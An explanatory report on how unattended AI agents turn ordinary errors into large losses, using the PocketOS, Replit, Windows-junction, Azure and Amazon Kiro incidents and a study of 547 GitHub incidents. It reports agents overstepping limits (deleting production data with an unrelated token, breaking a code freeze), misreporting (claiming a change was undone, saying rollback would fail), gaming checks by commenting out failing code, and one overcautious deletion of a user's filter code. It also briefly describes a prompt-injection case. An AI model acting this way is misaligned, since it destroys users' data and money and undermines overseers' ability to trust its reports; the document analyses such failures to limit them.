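# Fast, costly mistakes by unattended AI agents: where the risk comes from and how to limit it

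## What is an unattended agent, and what changes when nobody is watching?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with software tools. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model reports that the task is finished. Agents now write and test code, change records in company databases and answer customers. An agent is unattended when its actions take effect without a person checking each one first or watching as it runs. It may be working overnight, or in a background window while its user is in a meeting.

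*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, notes that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they write, whereas agents can cause it directly. For example, an agent mistakenly deleted a database at the software company PocketOS. A person watching an agent has some chance of catching an error, but when nobody is watching, the only protection is whatever the surrounding software enforces.

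### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, gives a small example. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the piece of a program that reads structured text. The agent can read the code, run approved tests and submit its fix as a draft pull request, a proposed change for colleagues to review. It is not allowed to put code into production.

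*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes the steps such an agent goes through, using the company's coding agent, Codex. A program called the harness puts the developer's request into a longer prompt, along with standing instructions, a list of available tools, and a note of which folder the agent is working in and which folders it may write to. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Suppose it requests the command that prints the parser's source file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The model then requests a test run, and one test fails. It requests an edit, then another test run. When the tests pass, it requests the draft pull request and writes a closing message, which returns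 control to the developer.

All of that is a single turn, which Bolin notes could contain hundreds of tool calls. When the record grows too long for the model, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. An agent late in a long job therefore works partly from a condensed account of its earlier steps.

The model only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how the harness translates that text into actions and translates the outcomes back into input. Some of these actions require credentials. Printing a file on the developer's machine needs no new password, but opening a pull request means proving to the code-hosting service that the request is legitimate, usually with a token. The token's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. If that scope also covers merging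 changes or deleting the repository, the service will accept those requests too, whatever the developer intended.

The harness may not confine all of the agent's tools, though people often assume it does. In Codex, according to Bolin, the sandbox (an enforced boundary on the files and networks a program can reach) covers the shell tool that Codex supplies, but tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

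### Three degrees of supervision

How much of this loop a person sees depends largely on settings. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes autonomy as a harness setting that can be adjusted for each task and tool.

At the tightest setting, a person approves every action. In the parser job, the developer would get a permission prompt before each command and edit, and the agent would wait for their approval. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default until August 2026.

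With a looser setting, commands run as the model requests them while the person watches and can interrupt, for example if the agent starts working in the wrong folder. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework, describes a similar level, "eyes on", at which failures become actions rather than advice, though supervision and reversibility still limit the harm. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani puts the centre of gravity of software work roughly here, with the user handing over a bounded task and staying nearby, mostly uninvolved but able to interrupt. But a user who is answering email in another window can interrupt only after noticing that something is wrong, and many destructive commands finish in a second or two.

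*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes a top level of autonomy at which the user can only read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. Users can't use the switch while asleep, and they may not read the log until the next morning. Some agents run without a person involved even at the start, because an event such as an incoming message triggers them.

Two arrangements blur these distinctions. An escalation trigger lets the agent run alone but halts it for human input when it reaches, say, sensitive data or an irreversible operation. An automated check can also replace the person, as it now does in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a second model that reviews each proposed action and blocks those it classifies as risky. An agent running under such a check while its user sleeps is still unattended, whether or not the check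 works well.

### Why people leave agents alone, and for how long

The most obvious reason to leave an agent unattended is to save time. If a job takes 300 tool calls and each approval takes ten seconds, the user spends 50 minutes approving them, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating. Watching the agent work is not much better, since the user could spend that time starting another. Companies also want agents to work at night. Nuro, one of the customers Anthropic cites, has research agents work overnight and return finished pull requests by morning. Anthropic also reports that business users of the automated check ship about 25% more pull requests, though the teams that adopted it may already have been busier.

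People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of usage data, found that newer users of Claude Code automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to active monitoring. That seems plausible for many of them, but an interruption shows only that someone was present for that turn. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

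Most runs are still short, and the median turn in the same data lasted about 45 seconds. The growth was in the longest turns, where the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These figures are nearly a year old and come from one product.

Use inside OpenAI is much heavier. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026, while employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, which is possible only with several agents running at once. The count excludes jobs run from batch scripts, which are presumably among the least watched. People outside the company used agents far less, and about two thirds of them never had two running at once in the week the researchers examined. OpenAI's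 *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

A single run can also last a long time. *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026) describes an experiment that gave the agent full access, an empty repository and a single task, building a design tool. The agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote some 30,000 lines of code. Because the repository started empty, it held no existing work for the agent to destroy.

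These figures don't show whether anyone was watching, but nobody can follow 71 hours of work in a day, so much of the work done for the heaviest users must go unwatched. The length of a run is also different from the size of the task, which researchers usually measure by how long a person would need to do it. On that scale, agents have improved quickly. EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), reported OpenAI's estimate that in October its agents completed 35% of research tasks worth four to eight human hours without help, up from 13% in March. People are leaving agents alone with work that still often needs a person, since about two thirds of those tasks failed or needed someone to step in.

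### The same invoice, handled three ways

Routine office work is the easiest place to see what an absent person would have contributed. OpenAI's guide describes a hypothetical case in which an employee, a conventional program and an agent process the same invoices.

All three reach the same result with an approved invoice. The employee compares it with the purchase order and submits it, the program matches it against fixed rules, and the agent interprets it and pays through approved tools. Suppose the company's subscription to a document-signing service is then unexpectedly about to lapse, which would stall invoice processing. The employee recognises that renewing would be a new commitment and asks someone with the authority to decide. The program has no rule for renewals, so it stops. The agent may infer that renewing would help the task and try to make the payment.

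The renewal could pass every technical check, with the vendor on the permitted list and the amount under the limit. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The guide's contrast between agents, employees and conventional programs is too tidy, since employees also sign things they shouldn't and a program with a bad rule will apply it thousands of times. Still, an agent awkwardly combines a person's ability to improvise with the speed of software, and it doesn't tend to ask first, as employees do, or stop, as conventional programs do.

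If someone must approve each action, they see the payment request for a subscription and can ask why the agent wants it. Someone who is only watching might catch the request if they are quick. If nobody is there, the contract is in place by the time anyone looks, and they may not even find out that there was a decision to make. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that an agent typically proceeds silently, leaving no log of the assumption it made to fill a gap.

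### Measuring what an agent could do

The guide also defines three terms for assessing an agent before leaving it unattended. An agent's *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. Its *blast radius* is the harm still possible with the enforced limits in place. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most serious result it can produce before another independent decision is needed.

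An agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies has a wide reachable surface, because it reads case files that may hold payment disputes or medical details and prepares text for people outside the company. If a member of staff must press send, the worst reply the agent can write remains a draft until someone reads it. But as OpenAI notes, that approval does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive data or prevent disclosure through another permitted path. If the agent can also search the web, a query containing a customer's name and complaint can leave the company before any draft exists. That query is part of the blast radius and may well be the maximum completed effect. Blocking web search, or letting the agent open only the case in hand, would shrink both. Asking the agent in its prompt to be discreet would not, because a prompt does not enforce limits on what the agent can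 do.

If the agent can send its own replies at night, its reachable surface barely changes, because it was already preparing messages for customers. But the maximum completed effect grows from a bad draft to a delivered message, which might offer a refund the company never intended or reveal one customer's details to another. The total harm grows with the number of such replies sent before morning.

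Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The estimate is rough because it relies on a model's reading of individual tool calls. At that rate, 500 tool calls would include four irreversible actions on average, and such actions are surely more common in jobs like this one.

Engineers at Anthropic describe two ways to limit the damage an agent can cause: supervising what it does and restricting what it is able to do. Leaving an agent unattended removes most of the human supervision, which was already weaker than it looks because users approve nearly all permission prompts. Limiting the damage then depends mostly on the enforced restrictions.

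### Honest errors and attackers

The main concern with unattended agents is honest error in legitimate work, with no attacker involved. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian relay a typical case from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which probes AI systems for weaknesses. A user asks an agent to "get rid of" a specific record, and the agent deletes the entire database table. The user meant well and had every right to ask. Agents built to do harm, and models that might pursue hidden aims, raise different questions.

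Attackers matter where they exploit the same speed and access. In the parser job, OpenAI's guide supposes that the repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. This is prompt injection, in which material the agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The guide's remedy is to have repository rules block the unsafe change and to let the agent propose a fix but not merge one. This would work just as well if the agent had come up with the idea itself. The agent may still waste an afternoon or submit a harmful patch, but the patch does not reach production.

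## How does an ordinary mistake become a large loss?

An agent's mistake often does little harm, because a failing test exposes it or someone discards the edit. The loss becomes large when the mistake destroys something in one step, when software repeats it faster than anyone can react, or when it keeps costing money while nobody is checking. Each of these has happened in at least one publicly reported case, and in all of those cases a tired engineer could have made the original error.

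### One call that deletes everything

PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mostly car hire firms, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers relied on. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system where developers can test changes without affecting the live one.

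During the task the agent ran into a credential mismatch, which means roughly that its key was not the one the system expected. To fix the mismatch, it deleted a volume, a block of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It could have reported the problem and stopped instead. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, so this was an overeager action, a step beyond what the user authorised, taken to finish the task.

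Deleting a volume requires a token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent a single web request to Railway's API, which other programs use to give Railway instructions. The request contained the token, the command to delete a volume, and the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits that didn't indicate whether the volume held live data. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

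The backups PocketOS could see also disappeared. According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups inside that volume, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes them. The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the test and live systems shared the volume. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, is not a record of what led to the deletion, because a model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation. The guess does fit the events, however. The agent also quoted a standing instruction against destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code. The deletion was a web request to a hosting company, so the instruction did not literally cover it, but its purpose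 was plain enough.

Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but this made no difference to the deletion. By Saturday morning, people were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newest customers no longer had accounts in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them.

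More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's AI incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, seems to misread that figure as a 30-hour outage. PocketOS first got its customers working again from the old backup, with large gaps in the data. The missing data came back on Monday 27 April, when Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

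### Where PocketOS and Railway disagree

Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab accepts most of the sequence of events, including the instant deletion, but the two accounts differ on the token and the backups.

Crane claims that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, so that "every token is effectively root", meaning that it has the powers of the administrator account, which can do anything. Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access. An account token gives access to everything the customer has, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project, or to a single environment within it, such as staging. OAuth lets an outside application act for a user with the permissions that user has granted. The agent found an account token, the broadest of the four.

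Railway is right that narrower tokens existed. Before the incident, its documentation for users of its command-line tool already distinguished project tokens from account and workspace tokens. A separate page for developers of outside applications described OAuth tokens that expire after an hour and grant only the access the user approved.

Crane still has a point about operations, because Abdelwahab mentions no ordinary token that limits what the holder can do, such as one that can change domains but not delete storage. Workspace and project tokens limit only where the holder can act. With a token confined to staging, the agent could not have deleted a live volume. But PocketOS wanted this token to manage its services' domains, and those services were presumably live. A project token for the live environment might well have allowed the same deletion.

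Crane and Abdelwahab agree on how the token came to have so much access. Crane did not know that it could delete volumes and says no warning appeared when it was created. Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave the token more access than the job needed. As a result, someone who wanted to manage web addresses created a token with access to the whole account and left it in a file, where it did no harm until an agent searched for one.

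A customer planning for an accident can count only on the backups it knows how to restore. Abdelwahab says the deletion also marked PocketOS's backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable in Railway's control panel. Railway also keeps separate disaster copies at another site. The data was eventually recovered, which supports this account. Over the weekend, however, PocketOS could neither see those copies nor restore from them, and Railway could not yet promise a recovery.

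The same deletion made through Railway's control panel could have been undone within 48 hours. Railway has since extended delayed deletion to its API, so the same request today could also be undone.

A similar accident hit DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, alexeyondata describes relying too heavily on Claude Code during a move to Amazon's cloud. The agent wiped the live infrastructure of a platform holding two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. As in the earlier accident, the customer's own backups, in this case automatic snapshots, were lost with the original, and recovery depended on the hosting company. Amazon helped restore the database in about 24 hours, after its owner signed up for a support plan that added 10% to the bill.

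### Thousands of small deletions

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project on a Windows computer in 103 seconds. Each deletion was tiny, and the loss was large because there were so many of them.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. The agent completed most of the jobs, but one involved rebuilding a test environment. Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, a Russian report whose title begins "I broke something", describes that job in the most detail. The developer wanted an up-to-date mirror (a second copy of the project). An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a replacement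 that would delete the old copy first.

The old mirror contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to another place on the disk. Suppose the mirror has a junction named "data" that leads to the data folder in the real project. Opening it shows the project's files, as though the mirror held its own copy. Deleting the junction itself removes only the link, but deleting everything inside it removes the project's real files.

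The agent's script did the second of these. According to the developer's reconstruction, it left the junctions in place, followed them and deleted the files they led to. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 (about 13%) belonged to the old mirror, which the job was meant to delete. The developer counts the other 48,218 as live project files.

The script also reached the folder where git keeps the project's history, which developers normally use to restore old versions, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. The agent reported the damage only after the script had finished, in a message that addressed the developer by name and asked him to stop and read. The headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *'I broke something'*, comes from that message.

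Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The coverage goes back to one Reddit post, which is no longer online, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The mechanism is plausible, though, because people have long written cleanup scripts that mistakenly follow links into the wrong place.

The deletions were fast because the model wrote a loop and an ordinary program ran it. If the model had needed to request each deletion separately, each request would have made a round trip through the harness, taking perhaps a few seconds, and deleting 48,000 files would have taken more than a day. Instead, the harness probably received a single tool call, a request to run a script for clearing out an old mirror. A developer asked to approve that request might reasonably have said yes.

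### A bill that nobody reads

The third kind of loss does not require speed. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a study of 547 incidents reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes a developer who asked Claude Code to set up a small development environment on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The data was 35 megabytes, about as much as a dozen phone photographs.

The agent did not check how much data there was, what the different grades of database cost, or what the developer already had running. It set up a database meant for large businesses at $375 a month and duplicated other services the developer already had, without warning the developer about the cost. The environment worked, and the task looked finished.

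The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill. The developer estimated that the environment should have cost about $30. The database accounted for $2,250 of the bill, and the duplicate services presumably explain the rest.

This loss grew by a little over 50 cents an hour. Checking the account during the first month would have kept it to about $400, and checking in the first week would have kept it under $100. Nobody needed to act quickly or watch the agent work. Watching might not even have helped, because the commands would have looked normal to anyone who did not know Azure's prices.

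An emergency off switch for the agent would not have helped either, because the agent had finished long before most of the money was spent. Someone had to shut down the database, which required knowing that it existed and what it cost.

### A simple model of the loss

For a mistake that repeats or continues, a rough formula is enough:

loss = action rate × loss per action × time until stopped, up to a cap

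The maximum loss depends on how much the mistake can reach. In the Windows case, the loss was limited to the project because the script ran out of files. For a continuing charge, each month of billing can be counted as one action, and the loss may have no maximum unless someone has set a spending limit.

The Windows script deleted about 48,000 live files in 103 seconds, or roughly 466 a second. A person who stopped it after 10 seconds would have saved 90% of the files and lost about 4,660. A person who stopped it after 60 seconds would have saved 42% and lost about 27,960. These figures assume a constant rate, which is unlikely because the script was also deleting the mirror's own files during those 103 seconds.

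The loss from a single irreversible call does not depend on reaction time, because everything the call destroys is lost once the system accepts it. Crane's ten-minute alert could not have saved any more of the database than one the following week. The table shows how much would have been lost in each of the three cases if someone had stepped in at different times.

| Someone steps in after | PocketOS database | Windows project | Azure bill |
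|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | all of it | about 4,660 files | less than 1 cent |
| 60 seconds | all of it | about 27,960 files | about 1 cent |
| 8 hours | all of it | all 48,000 files | about $4 |
| 6 months | all of it | all 48,000 files | $2,400 |

For anyone thinking of leaving an agent alone, the useful number is the time until the loss reaches its maximum. The Windows script took 103 seconds, so a user who came back after five minutes would have found the same damage as one who came back in the morning. For an absent user, a fast loop is therefore no different from a single irreversible call. Only someone who is already watching and understands what is happening could stop the loop partway, and in this case the agent's warning came after the last file was gone.

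Other losses fall between these extremes and build up overnight. If a customer-service agent misreads a policy and sends a wrong $40 refund every two minutes, the company loses $1,200 an hour, or $9,600 over an eight-hour night. An hourly check would prevent most of that loss, as would a daily limit on refunds, which wouldn't require anyone to check.

The formula treats every action as equally harmful, which is often wrong. Many of the 48,000 project files may be temporary ones that the computer can regenerate, while the files holding the project's history would have let the developer recover the others. Deleting files in the wrong folder for a few seconds could therefore do more harm than deleting files elsewhere for a minute. The loss per action also depends on what copies exist. If the developer had copied the project to a remote server that morning, the script would have deleted just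 as many files just as fast, but the developer would have lost only a morning's work and had to restore the rest.

It also leaves out the harm that builds up before the data is restored. PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds, but its customers' difficulties grew through the weekend as they had more arrivals to reconstruct by hand and more new bookings to reconcile with old records. Nobody can react quickly enough to stop a deletion that fast, but good backups can greatly shorten the recovery.

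### Why agents carry on after an error

A person who has just deleted the wrong thing usually notices something odd and stops. Agents often continue, partly because they get no sign of the mistake. An error message appears when an action fails, but deleting the wrong volume succeeds, and the result looks the same as deleting the right one. Railway's system had carried out a valid request. The Windows script presumably met no errors either, since it had permission to delete every file it found.

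Such actions usually stem from a wrong belief about the environment. At PocketOS, the agent apparently believed that a volume belonged to staging alone, and on the Windows machine, the agent believed that everything inside the mirror's folders belonged to the mirror. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a similar near miss, in which an agent relied on project notes that were eight days out of date. It concluded from the notes that a website's sign-in system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild something that already existed. The agent could have corrected this belief by checking the live code, but its plan was consistent with the notes and gave it no particular reason to check.

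A person who works on a system every day picks up knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as which database the Saturday customers depend on. An agent starting a new session has only what is in its prompt and what it looks up. Abdelwahab argues that a person understands the difference between production and staging even when the API treats them alike, whereas an agent often does not. That argument favors a company whose API did treat them alike, and people also type commands into the wrong window.

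Mistakes also grow because developers train these models to complete tasks, so the models tend to work around obstacles. In the PocketOS case, the agent hit a credential mismatch and then lacked a token it needed to fix it. Stopping to ask would have left the task incomplete. Each step the agent took instead made some sense as a response to the previous one, but not as part of a routine job in a test system.

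The same pull can make an agent ignore a restriction that stands in its way. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a case in which a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code to a live web service without changing any existing code. The agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. When the developer objected, the agent reported that it had undone the change, but it had not. It also added a software library without checking that the library worked on the hosting platform, which crashed the live service and forced an emergency return to the earlier version. In another case, an agent that was supposed to fix mismatched data types disabled the failing code by turning it into comments, which removed both the errors and the checks that had produced them.

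These explanations are less certain than the events. Al Hasan and Biswas inferred the causes from users' bug reports, which seldom include a full record of the run. They examined 15 incidents closely and attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it, but they call that result preliminary. Saying that an agent was under pressure is also only shorthand for the observed behavior, which is that it kept issuing commands when a careful colleague would have asked a question.

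Repairs can then make the damage worse, because the agent plans them with the same misunderstanding of the environment that led to the error. One agent in the study detected a process using 401% of a processor's capacity, equivalent to four cores at full load, and responded by starting more servers. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a more drastic case involving a newer model. While trying to undo an earlier error, Claude Opus 5 mistook the user's home directory, which holds their personal files and settings, for a temporary backup and wiped it. Deleting a stray backup would have been sensible, but this deletion did far more harm than the error it was meant to correct.

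Abdelwahab overgeneralises in saying that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while agents keep going. Once the agent on the Windows machine had detected the damage, it told its user in plain terms to stop and read. Its report was prompt and apparently honest, but of little use because the destruction was complete.

An incorrect report from an agent can also prolong the loss. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent's commands still went through. Asked about the deletion afterwards, the agent produced the explanation that it had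 run commands without permission after database queries came back empty.

It also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data, whether the agent had made up its answer or lacked the information. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's account of the damage.

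Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development should never have been able to delete production data, and announced that the company would automatically separate development and production databases. Nine months later, a different agent working on a task in PocketOS's test system deleted that company's production database.

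## How often does this happen, and are newer models safer?

Accidents like those at PocketOS and Replit keep happening, but public reports don't show how often, because nobody counts the similar jobs that go well. Controlled tests record both outcomes, and in one such test the newest models overstep far less than a recent predecessor. Total harm may still be rising, because people are giving agents much more work and wider access.

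### What users report

The study by Al Hasan and Biswas, which supplied several of the cases above, covers the widest range of failures. They collected 16,586 GitHub issues, which are public bug reports and feature requests, from the pages of 13 AI models and coding tools. They used a vote among three language models to pick out posts describing a safety failure, which left 789. The first author and two annotators then read those and discarded setup errors, feature requests and bugs that had done no operational harm, leaving 547 confirmed failures.

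The first author drew up a list of failure types from earlier research and 118 of the posts. The annotators practised on 100 posts together, then classified 30 and 39 posts on their own. Their agreement with the first author was 0.93 and 1.00, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. So the categories are clear enough for different people to apply in the same way, though they all relied on the posters' own accounts of what happened, which may be wrong.

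These are the most common types, plus leaked secrets:

| What the agent did | Incidents | Share of the 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Got around an access limit | 100 | 18.3% |
| Lost track of earlier context | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claimed to have done something it had not | 86 | 15.7% |
| Exposed credentials or other sensitive data | 44 | 8.0% |

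One incident can appear in several rows. The Replit accident, for example, would count as both a broken instruction and a destructive operation. In a typical authorisation bypass, an agent used a file path that led out of its permitted folder, then edited source files in a separate project. Al Hasan and Biswas also reviewed 185 research papers on failures of AI-written code and found none that dealt with destructive operations or authorisation bypasses. Ten dealt with copyright, which came up in one of the 547 incidents.

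The coders rated 326 incidents, about 60%, as high or critical. Of these, 150 were critical, meaning the harm was immediate and irreversible, and 176 were high, meaning the harm was severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work. The critical incidents involved very different losses. One was the $2,400 Azure bill, and another was an eight-hour session in which an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and damaged 23 days of work.

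The most common consequence was a system that stopped working properly, which happened in 411 incidents. Users lost data in 170, suffered a security breach in 101 and lost money in 48. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute the financial losses mainly to agents setting up oversized cloud services, but they count only two such incidents, so most of the 48 presumably had other causes.

Fixing bugs and setting up or configuring systems account for over 65% of the incidents, whereas writing documentation accounts for 46 incidents and optimising code for 18. About two thirds of the reported failures in bug fixing and setup were high or critical, compared with less than half in documentation and optimisation. This makes sense because bug fixing and setup require permission to change files and settings. The exact counts deserve some caution because some incidents seem to appear under both tasks. The destructive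 operations listed under bug fixing (77) and setup (65) add up to 142, but the whole dataset has only 134.

The coders also inferred causes from the users' reports. The most common, in 244 incidents, was "instruction prioritization failure", in which the agent dropped a constraint the user had set, such as leaving the database alone, while pursuing the main goal. In 141 incidents the agent handled something sensitive, such as a sign-in module, as if it were any other text file. In 136 it acted on a mistaken understanding of the system, and in 134 it misconfigured a tool or service, often because it relied on its training instead of checking. In another 122 it took shortcuts that satisfied a visible measure of success, such as passing a test, without fixing the problem.

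Safety training caused a few of the failures. In one case, a developer was building a filter to block offensive usernames on a website, which required a list of offensive words. The agent treated the list as a policy violation and deleted the code, even though the developer had selected "no" when asked to allow the change.

### Complaints have no denominator

The 547 posts that passed the screening are 3.3% of the 16,586 examined, but this is not the rate at which agents fail. The share would fall if more people posted feature requests. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of tasks that agents attempted, which GitHub's issue pages don't record. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate the probability of failure per task.

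A count of complaints can make a tool look worse just because more people use it. If one coding tool has a million users and 300 reported deletions, and another has 10,000 users and 30 reported deletions, the first has ten times as many reports but only a tenth as many per user. Claude Code features heavily in the dataset, which its compilers attribute to the tool's popularity and busy issue page. The comparison of tasks has the same problem, since developers may ask agents to fix bugs far more often than to write documentation.

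People also choose what to report. A developer who has lost three weeks of work has a strong reason to post about it, while one whose agent made a small mess will probably clean it up and move on. A company may prefer to keep a large loss private, and nobody reports a loss they haven't noticed, as with the Azure database for its first six months. The true number of failures is therefore surely far higher than the 547 counted, but a typical failure is probably less serious than the 60% rated high or critical would suggest.

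The study's claim that agents "rarely fail safely" has a similar weakness. When an agent gets stuck, stops and asks for help, its user has nothing to complain about, so safe failures hardly ever enter the data.

These complaints also can't show whether newer models are safer. The number of failure labels rose from 47 in June 2025 to 182 in August, fell to 99 in October and rose again to 179 in December. An increase in users could explain a rise like that even if the agents didn't change. Cases of lost context fell from 22 in September to five in January 2026, and Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models able to handle longer records may be the reason. They can't confirm this because the posts don't consistently identify the model. The data also end in January 2026, before any of today's leading models came out.

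To measure the rate of these mistakes per task, a company running agents would have to log every task, with the model version, the permissions and whether anyone was watching. Someone would then check what the agent actually changed in a random sample of tasks, including ones that appeared to succeed. Some checks would need repeating months later to catch continuing costs. For a rate per action, it makes most sense to count only tool calls that can change something, because harmless file reads are little evidence of how dangerous a deletion is.

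Measuring rare harms requires large samples. If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen tasks and find no harm, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that an agent causes harm in fewer than one task in 10,000, they would therefore need to check about 30,000 tasks and find no harm. A company could reduce the work by checking a larger share of the tasks that involve destructive commands and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

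### Disagreement over what counts

To calculate an accident rate, people also have to agree on which accidents to blame on the agent. That can be hard, as it was after an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report, describes a 13-hour interruption to a customer system in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee told the newspaper, in remarks repeated by The Stack, that two outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" and that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

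Amazon published a reply the next day, blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the incident briefly interrupted Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. According to Amazon, the underlying problem was a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), which could have caused the same trouble with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. Amazon also called the claim of a second outage "entirely false". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

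The newspaper and Amazon contradict each other about the second outage. Outsiders have little basis for deciding who is right, because the newspaper relied on unnamed employees and Amazon sells Kiro. The two accounts differ much less about the December event. Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's account is compatible with Kiro having overly broad permissions. If both are right, Kiro chose to delete the environment, and its permissions allowed it to.

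"Coincidence" therefore seems the wrong word. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same thing. But how much the agent contributed depends on how often an engineer facing that problem would have chosen to delete the whole environment, and neither account covers this. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which makes sense whichever explanation is right.

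However, anyone compiling accident statistics would have to choose how to classify the outage. Sorting incidents by who or what issued the command would put it under AI agents, while sorting them by underlying fault might put it under access control. The second method would also remove the PocketOS deletion from the AI agent count, since the token in that case had too much access as well.

Amazon had a similar dispute in March 2026, after several outages on its shopping website and app. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the one that involved AI tools, an engineer followed incorrect advice that a tool took from an outdated internal wiki. A person made the change, so this was not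 an agent accident in the usual sense. But Amazon's description of the cause as "unrelated to AI" goes too far, because the bad advice came from an AI tool.

### More tools that change things

Even without a failure rate, it helps to know how often agents make changes and how often they only read, because an agent limited to reading can still leak information but can't delete a database.

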